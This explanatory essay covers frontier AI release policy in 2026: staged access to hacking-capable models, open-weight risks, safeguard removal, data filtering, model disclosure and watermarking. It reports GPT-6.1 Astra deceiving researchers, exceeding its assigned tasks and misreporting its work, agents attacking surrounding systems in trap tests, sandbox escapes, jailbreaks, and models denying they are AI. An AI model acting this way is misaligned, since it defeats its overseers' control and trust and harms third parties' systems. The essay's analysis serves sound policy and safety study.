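When OpenAI began the staged release of GPT-2 in February 2019, it held back the largest version for fear that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations in bulk. By November it had seen no strong evidence of misuse and published that version too. Two recent graduates had already released their own replication in August, so the delay kept such a model from the public for a few months at most.

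Many people have since treated the episode as a joke. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, agrees that GPT-2 was harmless but defends the delay, because OpenAI didn't know what it had or what effects text on demand would have. This verdict is fairer, since OpenAI had to decide in February with what it knew then. The public also lost little from the delay.

By 2026, developers had much more specific evidence of danger, and more ways to limit access.

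| Decision | What the public got | What selected users got | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | No access | Partners maintaining important software could use it for cybersecurity | Invited groups tested the model; everyone else could read Anthropic's reports |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June) | Fable 5, with classifiers | Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted | AISI tested hacking ability and safeguards; anyone could try Fable 5 |
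| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Astra, with its strongest cyber functions blocked | A small group of testers could do advanced cyber work, with wider access for defenders to follow | Outside red-teamers took part; anyone with access could try the restricted version |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (planned for October) | No access | No announced access | The public could not try the model |

Claude Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and turn many of them into working attacks with little human guidance. An outside tester reported that the model completed a simulated attack on a company network, a task that would take an expert more than ten hours. The model failed in a simulation of industrial equipment, and the simulated networks lacked many of the defences of real ones. METR and Epoch AI, two research organisations that measure AI abilities, also tested the model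 before release. Anthropic published a redacted risk report and planned to ask internal and external reviewers whether the redactions were appropriate.

Anthropic reasoned that the model's skills would help defenders but would also speed up attacks if everybody had them. It monitored its partners' use without blocking their requests, so that they could do defensive work. It also stated that the RSP did not require it to withhold the model. One of the year's most cautious decisions therefore came from the judgement of the people in charge rather than from a threshold. They deserve credit for it, but their successors could decide differently without breaking any rule.

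Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights. The public gets most of the model's usefulness and vetted partners get the rest, but only the classifiers and the vetting separate the two versions. To launch sooner, Anthropic chose classifiers that block too much over ones that miss too much, so they blocked legitimate questions from biologists and security workers. In the successor, Fable 5.1, Anthropic let all users search source code for vulnerabilities, but kept a wide safety margin elsewhere because the model had become better at hacking.

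OpenAI slowed the public release of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 7 August 2026). It also paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited that summer's Hugging Face incident as another reason for caution. In that incident, OpenAI's own agents compromised another company's systems during a test.

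By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. In expert-led tests, Astra had broken out of a well-protected browser and run commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI also built traps based on the Hugging Face incident to see whether a model would attack surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of these tests and Astra in none. In separate jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still complied with about 1 in 12, so OpenAI added classifiers and monitoring.

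OpenAI had set the threshold, run these tests, and judged the safeguards sufficient. At launch, OpenAI (2026) described Astra as the most capable model it had broadly deployed and its first at the Critical level. It responded to that rating by strengthening safeguards rather than withholding the model. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that users could have the model review code for security but could not have it create exploits. The restrictions also affected people who had nothing to do with hacking. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that its monitoring might interrupt legitimate tasks, and that interrupted tasks in the API would stop without giving the user a chance to review them.

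OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model had not followed instructions, had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. OpenAI described the problem more mildly, saying the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). Both accounts could describe the same test results, and outsiders who can't run the model have no good way to tell which is fairer. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, meaning the one that best kept to its instructions and limits. Developers evidently need to test each new version, even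 when the previous one did well.

On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), it was the company's first public model rated High for AI self-improvement, which is the ability to speed up the development of new AI. Because of the rating, OpenAI extended its monitoring and tightened its filters. To show that the extra weeks had solved the original problem, OpenAI would need to publish both models' results on the same tests of scope and honest reporting.

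### Would a rival release it anyway?

A common objection to holding a system back is that a rival will take the lead, so the public will face the danger anyway while the careful firm loses customers, researchers and influence over the rules. This argument became prominent in February 2026, when Anthropic removed from version 3.0 of its RSP the unconditional pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

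The argument depends on a rival having an equally dangerous model, releasing it soon, and taking less care. None of these conditions held during Mythos Preview's first two months. In June, AISI found that it still outperformed GPT-5.5, the strongest fully public model AISI had tested, on expert-level hacking tasks. When OpenAI released Astra in September, it also restricted the most dangerous functions. A delay can be worthwhile even if a rival eventually catches up, because it gives people time to repair software. Anthropic's partners had at least two months to do so before the public had a comparable model.

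Thompson replies that the same excuse would clear every developer of blame, but the exception also has a practical problem. According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, leading American AI companies are often only a few months apart. If a few months is not a significant lead, none of them has one, and each can point to the others as its reason to continue. The exception would apply most often when competition is fiercest and developers are most tempted to cut corners.

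In Anthropic's defence, a conditional pledge it will keep is better than an unconditional one it would break under pressure. Breaking a promise in a crisis would also make people doubt the company's other promises. These are good reasons to be honest about the limits of a pledge, but they don't show that pausing would be useless.

Anthropic's conduct since then suggests that a company can slow down without a pledge or a long lead. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that no incident had forced the delay and that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees to safety and security work. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*,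 reported that Amodei said he might extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Accounts differ on how much has stopped. Scripps News, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models, whereas Rojas described a delay to an unreleased generation that leaves the current models available.

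The objection is stronger against long pauses. Mathur puts the usual gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months, so a six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of it. If every American company delayed for a year, the whole gap would be gone. If only one did, it would lose its customers to domestic rivals long before then. Amodei has called for laws that would let regulators block the training or release of any company's model if the risks were unacceptable. Until such laws exist, a developer that cites competition as a reason to release should be able to name the rival model it fears and explain why a limited release wouldn't be enough.

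## Does publishing a model's weights change what its developer owes?

Anthropic could give Mythos 5 to vetted partners and a restricted version to everyone else because it kept the weights. A developer that publishes its weights can't give different users different levels of access. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that a developer can publish a hosted model's weights later but can't undo their publication.

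A developer that publishes a model's weights still has duties, but it must meet most of them before anyone downloads the model. Developers are responsible for a system partly because they control it, but a developer that chose to give up control can hardly use its lack of control as an excuse.

### What the developer gives up

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered people excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published that August and that people were downloading over 3 million times a month. If gpt-oss had the same fault, OpenAI could ask model hubs to take it down, but everyone with a copy could keep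 using and sharing it. A corrected version would reach only the people who installed it.

The developer also can't see a fraudster who runs the model on his own computer to write messages in a pharmacy's name. Some monitoring is still possible when people rent an open model from a hosting company, because the host knows which model it is running. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) suggests that developers could work with these hosts to detect misuse. The largest models need expensive hardware, so many users will go through a host, but a careful criminal will avoid one.

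Removing the safeguards is often easy. A filter is a separate program that users can choose not to run, and further training can undo refusal training. Casper and colleagues report that people have altered thousands of open text models to remove their safeguards, and that altered image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Most users don't need the skill to do this, because one expert team can remove a model's safeguards and republish it, perhaps with a backdoor added. Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safeguards by accident. For example, a pharmacy that trained its copy on its own leaflets might end up with a model that refuses less than before.

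### What the public gains

A pharmacy that runs an open model on its own computers doesn't have to send customers' questions about their medicines to another company. It can also adapt the model more freely, for instance to a language that large developers neglect, and it avoids the cost of training. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to train Meta's Llama 2 models cost about $6 million in 2024 prices.

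Researchers gain even more from published weights. Some studies of how a model works internally require its weights, and others require a model without safety filters. If a developer only hosts its model, it may also retire it, after which nobody can repeat experiments on it. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, with enabling independent safety research on a system close to the best available.

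Open weights also spread power. The developer of a hosted model alone decides which topics it will discuss, whereas people who hold a model's weights can set different limits. If thousands of services depend on one company's model, a fault in that model affects all of them at once. A wider choice of models reduces that danger.

Kapoor and colleagues caution that weights don't reveal the training data, so outsiders still can't trace a bias to its source or check whether the developer trained the model on the test questions. They add that developers of open models receive less feedback from users, which makes the models harder to improve.

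### Marginal risk

The possibility of misuse alone is a poor reason to withhold an open model. Kapoor and colleagues consider marginal risk, the harm that an open model adds to what closed models and existing tools already allow. They applied their six-step test for this risk to sexual images of real people made without consent.

| Step | Altered sexual images |
|---|---|
| Who would do what? | Individuals or online groups make images of people they know or of public figures |
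| How large is the risk without open models? | Already serious: people have long used Photoshop for this, and a Telegram bot using older techniques made over 100,000 images of women |
| What defences exist? | Social media platforms can remove images, and the non-profit Stop NCII coordinates removals |
| What do open models add? | Someone can adapt a model to a particular person, after which non-experts can use it; hosted developers can block such requests, but users of open models easily get round the blocks |
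| How easily can others defend against the addition? | With difficulty, since many image models run on a phone or laptop, though platforms can remove versions made for this purpose |
| What remains uncertain? | Whether new laws will work when people share images through anonymous or encrypted channels |

Kapoor and colleagues conclude that open models add considerably to this harm. Because others can do little after the weights are published, a developer of an open image model should act before release, for example by removing sexual images from the training data and testing how easily users can restore the model's ability to generate such images.

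In the same paper, published in February 2024, they judged that open models posed a low marginal risk of helping attackers find software flaws, partly because they knew of no attacker who had used one successfully. Hosted models have since turned flaws in real browsers into working attacks, so a developer would have to repeat the test for a 2026 model. They also examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left steps of the test incomplete. Those six studies hadn't established what open models added to the dangers, though the dangers may still be real.

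Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't settle by itself whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh the added harm against the benefits and can't cover dangers nobody has thought of. Its baseline also moves, because each release becomes the standard of comparison for the next. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, Alibaba's open Qwen3 model of July 2025 scored about 146 and Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 of April 2026 scored about 152. If ten releases in a row each raised the number of successful attacks by 5%, every developer could truthfully call its own contribution small, but attacks would have risen by 63% in total.

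### Testing the worst version

OpenAI considered both total and marginal risk before it published gpt-oss. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked whether attackers could train the model to reach the company's High threshold in biology or cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. A model reaches this threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

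Developers of open models had mostly reported how often their models refused harmful requests, which gives little assurance of safety when users can remove the refusals. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore retrained gpt-oss as an attacker might. They assumed the attacker was a skilled team that could spend at least a million dollars on computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch. First they trained the model until it refused almost no unsafe requests. Then they trained one version on biology, with specialist data and a web browser, and another on 264 hacking exercises.

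OpenAI's researchers compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a hosted model that the company had rated below High. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the rest. It still fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In tests with SecureBio, a non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1. The alterations hardly improved its hacking, and neither it nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High, and the company released the model.

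This is a much better test than counting refusals, because it measures the model an attacker could have rather than the one the developer publishes. But Wallace and colleagues used fairly small datasets and simple tools, so a determined attacker might get further. They also compared gpt-oss with other open models without giving those models the same training, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it probably was.

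A more lasting problem is that the study could measure only what 2025 methods could get out of the model. Attackers in 2028 will have better methods to use on the same weights. A developer should therefore want an open model to fall well short of a threshold. Tse and colleagues likewise recommend stricter thresholds for open models than for hosted ones.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Besides training a model to refuse, a developer can filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered data and one on the unfiltered data.

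Their filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list linked to dangerous biology. In one version, a small classifier then reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The strictest version discarded all the flagged documents, 8.42% of the pretraining set. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used to train a model. The filtered models scored no better than chance on one set of questions about harmless knowledge related to biological weapons, and their knowledge of other subjects didn't noticeably suffer.

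O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens (fragments of text) about the missing subjects. This mostly failed, whereas safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. But the filtered models could still use a passage containing the answer when the researchers supplied one, and could do the same with passages found through a search engine. Adding a safeguard that disrupts the model's handling of harmful text helped with this, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the passages.

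A safeguard that withstands many steps of further training can still cost little to remove. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the computing needed to reverse the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard would cost less than $100. They tested filtering by removing viral proteins from the training data of protein language models. Filtering reduced ability with viral proteins more in larger models. Restoring that ability also cost more in larger models, but only about $80 even for the largest, which had 3 billion parameters.

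Both estimates assume that the attacker already has suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues think data is the likely obstacle, because the collection they used and its tests cost over $200,000 to make. In biology, that may be true of a laboratory's unwritten know-how, but the need for data is a weak defence when the missing material is in a public database, as protein sequences are.

Newer methods may make safeguards more expensive to remove. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical texts and also actively suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining. Restoring that knowledge to a model with 1 billion parameters took over 20 times as much training text as it did after filtering alone. If the same ratio applied to a safeguard that costs $100 to remove, removal would cost $2,000, which would still not stop a serious group. Medicine was only a convenient test subject, but it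 illustrates a drawback of the approach, because a model that knew no medicine would be useless to a pharmacy.

That drawback limits where developers can use filtering. Casper and colleagues find that it works best for whole fields of science and poorly against toxic language or narrow topics. They leave open whether it could help with hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Partial filtering may also achieve little. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect on the model's biology scores.

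Filtering is still worth doing where it works, because it stops people who lack the data or the skill to retrain a model. But it doesn't entitle a developer to claim that nobody can make the model dangerous. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that a developer could add the removed material back fairly efficiently, which would let it publish the filtered model and host a version with that knowledge for vetted users.

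### Open now, later or never

The best argument for open release is that keeping weights closed gives a few companies lasting control over a technology that schools, hospitals and governments will depend on. Those companies can raise prices, withdraw a model, or decide which research to allow. Outsiders would have to trust much of what the companies said about safety. Safeguards on hosted models also fail, since people jailbreak the models and sometimes remove the safeguards through the developer's own fine-tuning service. Releasing a model well below the best available usually adds little danger, and keeping it closed hurts everyone who could have used it.

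Opponents can reply that wrongly publishing a model's weights is worse than wrongly withholding them. A developer can publish withheld weights later, but it cannot control copies of published ones, and the victims may be people who never used the model. No safeguard yet reliably survives retraining, so an open model's safety depends mainly on what it cannot do, and this protection weakens as open models improve. OpenAI restricted Astra because of what it could do to well-protected computers, and those restrictions would be useless if the weights were public.

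Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different models. Most open models are far below the point where they would be dangerous, and their developers should be free to publish them after modest checks. For the few that are close to that point, the developer can host the model first and publish the weights some months later. In the meantime, the developer can see how people misuse the model, correct faults for everyone at once, and give defenders time to prepare.

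How long a developer should wait after a model's hosted launch before releasing its weights depends partly on what other open models can do. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. A developer that released a leading model's weights four months after its hosted launch would therefore, on average, add little to the general ability already available in open models.

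Four months is too short as a rule for dangerous abilities, though. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. An analysis on the forum LessWrong, *how far behind are open models*, argues that public benchmarks understate the general gap by almost a factor of two, which would make it nearly eight months. The newsletter Interconnects adds that such comparisons run models in simple standard set-ups, without the coding tools that developers train them to use. The lag also depends on what developers do, since no open models would appear if every developer waited for another to open a comparable one first.

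The developer should set conditions for publishing the weights as well as a date. It should publish them only after it has tested the model with the kinds of retraining an attacker could do, found no serious misuse that only hosting had limited, and given the makers of vulnerable software time to fix it. If the model can still do grave harm with its safeguards removed, the developer should keep it hosted, no matter how much time has passed.

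Z.AI, a Chinese developer, took roughly this route with GLM-5.3. It first let vetted security partners evaluate the model, then widened access and offered an API, and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. This account, from Tse and colleagues, shows that a developer can open a model in stages. But some of them work for Z.AI, so it is weak evidence that the evaluations were strict enough. Independent scrutiny of the decision to publish the weights is especially important because Epoch AI ranked GLM-5.3 as the strongest open model for cyber tasks in October.

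### After publication

The EU's AI Act exempts open models from some of its obligations, but a developer that can still prevent harm has a moral reason to do so. Kapoor and colleagues observe that there are no settled norms for dividing safety work between the developer of an open model and the people who build on it. They recommend that developers state which precautions they have taken and which they leave to others. The pharmacy would then know, for instance, that the developer had tested refusals but not advice about medicines, and that the pharmacy itself must supply filters and should retest the chatbot after any fine-tuning.

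If the developer learns that its model gives wrong answers about blood thinners, it should publish a corrected version, list the older versions that have the fault, and ask model hubs to attach a warning to them. The warning should describe the possible injury, because a pharmacy that has fine-tuned its copy will have to repeat that work on the new version and may not do so for an unexplained update.

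The developer can't monitor how people use the copies they run themselves, so it should also look for problems elsewhere. Tse and colleagues suggest checking altered copies on public hubs, watching for misuse of similar hosted models, and sharing early warnings with other organisations. When the developer finds a copy that someone has adapted to make sexual images of a real person, it can report the file to the hub, even though other copies will survive. A small company can't maintain every old model indefinitely, but it should announce when it will stop releasing fixes, so that a pharmacy that uses the model has time to move to another.

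## What should a developer disclose, and to whom?

Developers should tailor disclosures to each audience, because one long document for everyone will serve most readers badly. A warning about blood thinners helps only if it reaches people who can understand it and act on it. A daughter asking about her father's tablets needs a plain sentence on her screen. The pharmacy's technical staff need test results, and a regulator may need details that would be dangerous to publish.

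### Four audiences

| Audience | What it needs to know | What it can then do |
|---|---|---|
| Users | That they are talking to AI, which subjects it handles badly, and what the company does with their messages | Check an answer with a pharmacist, or keep a diagnosis to themselves |
| Deployers | Error rates on tasks like theirs, known faults, the safeguards they must supply, and when the model will change | Choose another model, add filters, retest after an update |
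| Regulators | Dangerous abilities, weaknesses in the safeguards, and serious incidents | Question the company, or order changes where the law allows |
| Research public (academics, journalists, non-profits) | Test methods and questions, an outline of the training data, and access to the model | Repeat the tests and look for faults the developer missed |

The father reads none of this, so his safety depends on whether other people act on what they learn. The pharmacy can do the most for him, and it needs specific information. A note that the model often misses interactions with blood thinners is more useful to it than a high average score on medical questions. It also needs to know when the model changes. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) examined what 13 AI companies publish about their main models. All 13 kept a public log of changes, but at least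 six, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, had not explained how they number and retire versions. Those companies' customers may struggle to tell which version they are using.

Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, recommend that a company that supplies a model disclose whom it supplies. They also ask deployers, who are closer to the users, to disclose information about those users and how the product adapts to them. The paper is about fairness, but a list of whom a company supplies would help with safety too, because a researcher who found the fault with blood thinners could warn every pharmacy on the list.

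### From model cards to system cards

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page document with each trained model. It would state the model's purpose, the data used to train and test it, and how well it worked for different groups of people. Their sample card for a program that detects smiles in photos gave separate error rates by age and sex. The program wrongly detected smiles on older men much more often than on other people, a difference that a single average would have hidden.

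A short card suits a program that does one thing, but not an open-ended generative system, so developers began to publish system cards. These concentrate on dangers and cover the filters and instructions as well as the model. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, compared harmful answers from an early version with answers from the launch version. But in its technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware and the make-up of its training data, citing competition and safety.

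Since then, the documents have generally become more informative about tests for dangerous abilities, but many leave out facts that Mitchell and colleagues would have put first. Wan and colleagues found that six of the 13 companies, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero for disclosing information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture.

### Reading a system card from 2026

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is among the more detailed ones, but a reader can verify only some of it.

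| What Anthropic reported | What a reader could check | What she would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 responded safely to 96.94% of harmful requests through the API | She can send Fable 5 requests of her own and see whether the results are similar | Anthropic's exact questions and grading rules |
| Mythos 5 turned known Firefox crashes into working exploits in 88.4% of attempts | She can judge whether the test was realistic, since Anthropic says which defences it left out | Access to the unrestricted model |
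| Pairs of experts using Mythos 5 did about 72.5 days' work in 16 hours | She can criticise the design, because Anthropic gives the number of pairs and how it estimated the time | Results from pairs who worked without the model |
| AISI found a jailbreak for single questions | She can ask AISI, which has no model to sell | The method, which would also help attackers |

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing evidence against its own safeguards and for describing its weaker experiments in enough detail for outsiders to criticise them. To reproduce a company's risk tests, however, outsiders also need the code and prompts, which IBM was the only company to publish in 2025, according to Wan and colleagues. Few companies publish their training code either, which further limits independent checks, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026).

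The pharmacy also can't answer its main question from the safety scores. They measure how the model responds to people who ask for something harmful, whereas the daughter asks an innocent question and may get a wrong answer. Readers also can't convert a failure rate into a number of harmful responses without knowing how many harmful requests people send. If people sent 100,000 a day through the API, a failure rate of 3.06% would mean 3,060 harmful responses a day. No company in the 2025 Index published detailed figures on how much people used its main model.

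A card published at launch can't cover what happens afterwards. The non-profit Partnership on AI reviews whether 13 developers share information about how their models are used, support research on the models' effects on society, and report incidents, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026).

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and late disclosure

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model without a model card, and within days it let people use the model for free. About three weeks later it published a six-page card, which critics said contained little information about tests for dangerous abilities. Google said it had tested the model before release and had planned to publish the documentation once the model left its experimental stage.

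Calling a model experimental makes little difference to the people who rely on its answers. A pharmacy choosing a model in those three weeks had to choose without the card, and nobody outside Google could have used the card to argue for a delay. Researchers lost less, since they could still study the results in April. Google's assurance that it had already tested the model also weakens its case for waiting to publish. If the results were ready, Google could have published a short version at launch, and if they weren't, it had released the model too early.

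The faster models are replaced, the less useful late documents become. Google offered Gemini 4 Argon in its app for five weeks, so a three-week delay would have covered more than half of that time. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI met the 2025 Index's standard of testing for risks before release and publishing the results with the model.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Index comes from researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, and its latest edition appeared in December 2025. It scores each company on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover what went into the model (such as data, labour and computing), 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. They settled the remaining cases by discussion, then let the companies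 respond.

The average score was 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, and Midjourney and xAI tied for last with 14. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35. Companies did worst on the properties of their training data, earning 15% of the points on average, compared with 69% for rules for acceptable use. Almost all published tests of what their models could do, which help to sell the product, but only three published evidence of how well their safeguards worked.

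The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. Much of the sharp fall in 2025 may come from changes in the test. Wan and colleagues replaced or revised all but nine of the indicators and made several stricter. They also added four companies, all of which scored below average. Without those four, the 2025 average would have been about 49.

Some companies disclosed less in 2025 than in 2024. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped disclosing its computing and energy use. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. One company that refused told the researchers that it did not regard itself as an AI developer.

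Seven companies wrote their own reports for the 2025 edition, and the researchers compiled the other six from public sources with help from an AI agent. This favours companies that can spare staff to write a report. Scores rose by almost ten points on average after companies had corrected and added to their entries, and Wan and colleagues acknowledge that effort strongly affects the result. A company can also earn some points by explaining that a supplier holds the missing figure. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) points out that the scores reflect what companies publish, not how good their models are. Published statements can also be clear but false.

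An earlier criticism came from Lambert, Gyges and colleagues (2023) in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*. They were responding to the first edition, for which the Index's researchers had gathered all the information themselves. The critics' main complaint, which the research group EleutherAI also published, was that the Index measures how well a company documents a commercial product. The 2025 results fit that description, since the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses. The Index also leaves out non-profit developers such as Ai2, so it gives no credit to some of the most open releases. Good product documentation is still most of what a pharmacy needs when choosing a supplier, so the Index is a reasonable guide for that purpose, though a poor one for judging whose model is safest.

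### Summaries of training data

IBM was the only company in the 2025 Index to name the sources of the data it had licensed. The EU's AI Act now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, whether or not they have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice. In the official template, developers list the main types of data and, for data they collected from the web, the largest domains by volume.

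Such a summary gives an author some idea of whether a developer used a website that carries her work, but it doesn't show whether the developer used a particular book. A pharmacy could learn that health forums were a large source and test the model's advice on painkillers more carefully. Neither could use the summary to trace a wrong answer to the text behind it. That would require much more detailed records, which a developer also needs for security.

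### Saying that it is AI

A user who mistakes an AI for a pharmacist may trust an answer she would otherwise have checked. An on-screen label can tell her she is talking to an AI, but deployers can leave it off, and she wouldn't see it on a phone call. Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure by Design*, therefore argue that a model should always identify itself as AI when someone asks directly. Under their rule, the model may still play a character, so it can answer yes to "Are you my girlfriend?" but not to "Are you a human?".

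The study, led by researchers at AISI, tested six models in text. Each model received 20 versions of the question under 35 standing instructions, with ten repetitions, for a total of 7,000 cases per model. GPT-4o graded the replies, and its grades were 99% accurate on a sample of 200 that two of the researchers checked. Evasive replies and claims to be human both counted as failures.

Gausen and colleagues found that most models identified themselves as AI almost every time when their instructions only told them to be helpful assistants, although one from the voice company Hume did so much less often. Giving a model a name, an age and a sex could push the rate below 50% for most of them, and telling it to stay in character reduced the rate further. When the instructions forbade the models to say they were AI, every model disclosed it in fewer than 1.5% of cases. Adding the instruction "Always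 disclose you are AI when asked" to that prohibition still left the models disclosing less than 25% of the time.

When asked spoken questions, GPT-4o disclosed more often than it did in text, while Hume's model showed no consistent difference. A developer therefore can't assume that a test in one form covers the other.

The study used single questions in English, and OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o as its leading model, so the percentages may not apply to current systems. But they show how easily an ordinary business could cause the problem. A pharmacy that calls its chatbot Jane to make it sound friendly may not realise that this makes it more likely to deny being a machine.

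Developers are in the best position to prevent models from denying that they are AI. They can train a model to be honest about this even when a deployer instructs otherwise, and they can add a filter that recognises when a user asks and corrects a false reply. Users could remove either measure from an open-weight model. For hosted models, developers have little excuse for leaving the problem to deployers, and their system cards should report how often the model discloses that it is an AI during role-play.

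A truthful answer about whether a system is an AI helps only people who think to ask. Gausen and colleagues concede that someone who hears a relative's cloned voice demanding a ransom probably won't ask. A widower who talks to a pharmacy's chatbot every night may already know that it is a machine. Disclosure keeps the developer honest with him, but he may become just as dependent on the chatbot as if he had not been told.

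### Marking what the system makes

People also come across AI output when there is nobody to ask about it, such as a picture on social media. Developers can attach a record to the file, embed a hidden signal in the content, or do both. The industry standard C2PA attaches a record of where the file came from and how it was edited. Tampering with the record is detectable, but a screenshot creates a new file without it.

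A watermark is a hidden signal in the content itself. One method for text, which John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, sorts the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words before the model chooses each word. The sorting looks random but depends on the preceding word and a secret key. The system then makes the model more likely to choose green words. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can detect the watermark by counting the green words.

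If half the vocabulary is green each time, about 100 words in an ordinary 200-word text will be green by chance. A watermarked text might have 140, which fewer than one in ten million ordinary texts would reach. If a student rewrites half of the words, the total falls to about 120, which roughly one in 350 ordinary texts would reach. A teacher who treated 120 as proof would wrongly accuse about three of every thousand honest students.

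Watermarks are easier to detect in longer texts because the detector has more words to count. In a follow-up study, Kirchenbauer and colleagues could still detect their watermark after people had paraphrased the text, but they needed about 800 tokens on average to do so with very few false alarms. Short messages are hard to identify even when unedited. About one in 120 unwatermarked 40-word messages would have the same 70% share of green words by chance, so a watermark would rarely expose a fraudster's text message. Google's SynthID uses a related method, and Google warns that thorough rewriting or translation can greatly weaken detection.

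Watermarks in images and audio can survive some compression and cropping, but determined attackers have removed them. A person who runs an open-weight model can also turn the marking off. A missing mark is therefore no evidence that a human made something. Developers should still mark what their systems produce, because most people don't try to remove the marks, so platforms can label a large share of AI content automatically. But developers shouldn't present marking as a defence against fraud.

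### Reasons for withholding

A full account of how a classifier works might show attackers how to avoid it, and the details of a successful jailbreak would let others repeat it. Developers can justify withholding these details, but they can still publish that testers succeeded and how long it took. Security also justifies less secrecy than companies sometimes suggest. Eight of the 13 companies in the 2025 Index described how they protect their weights from theft, including Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason not to disclose other information.

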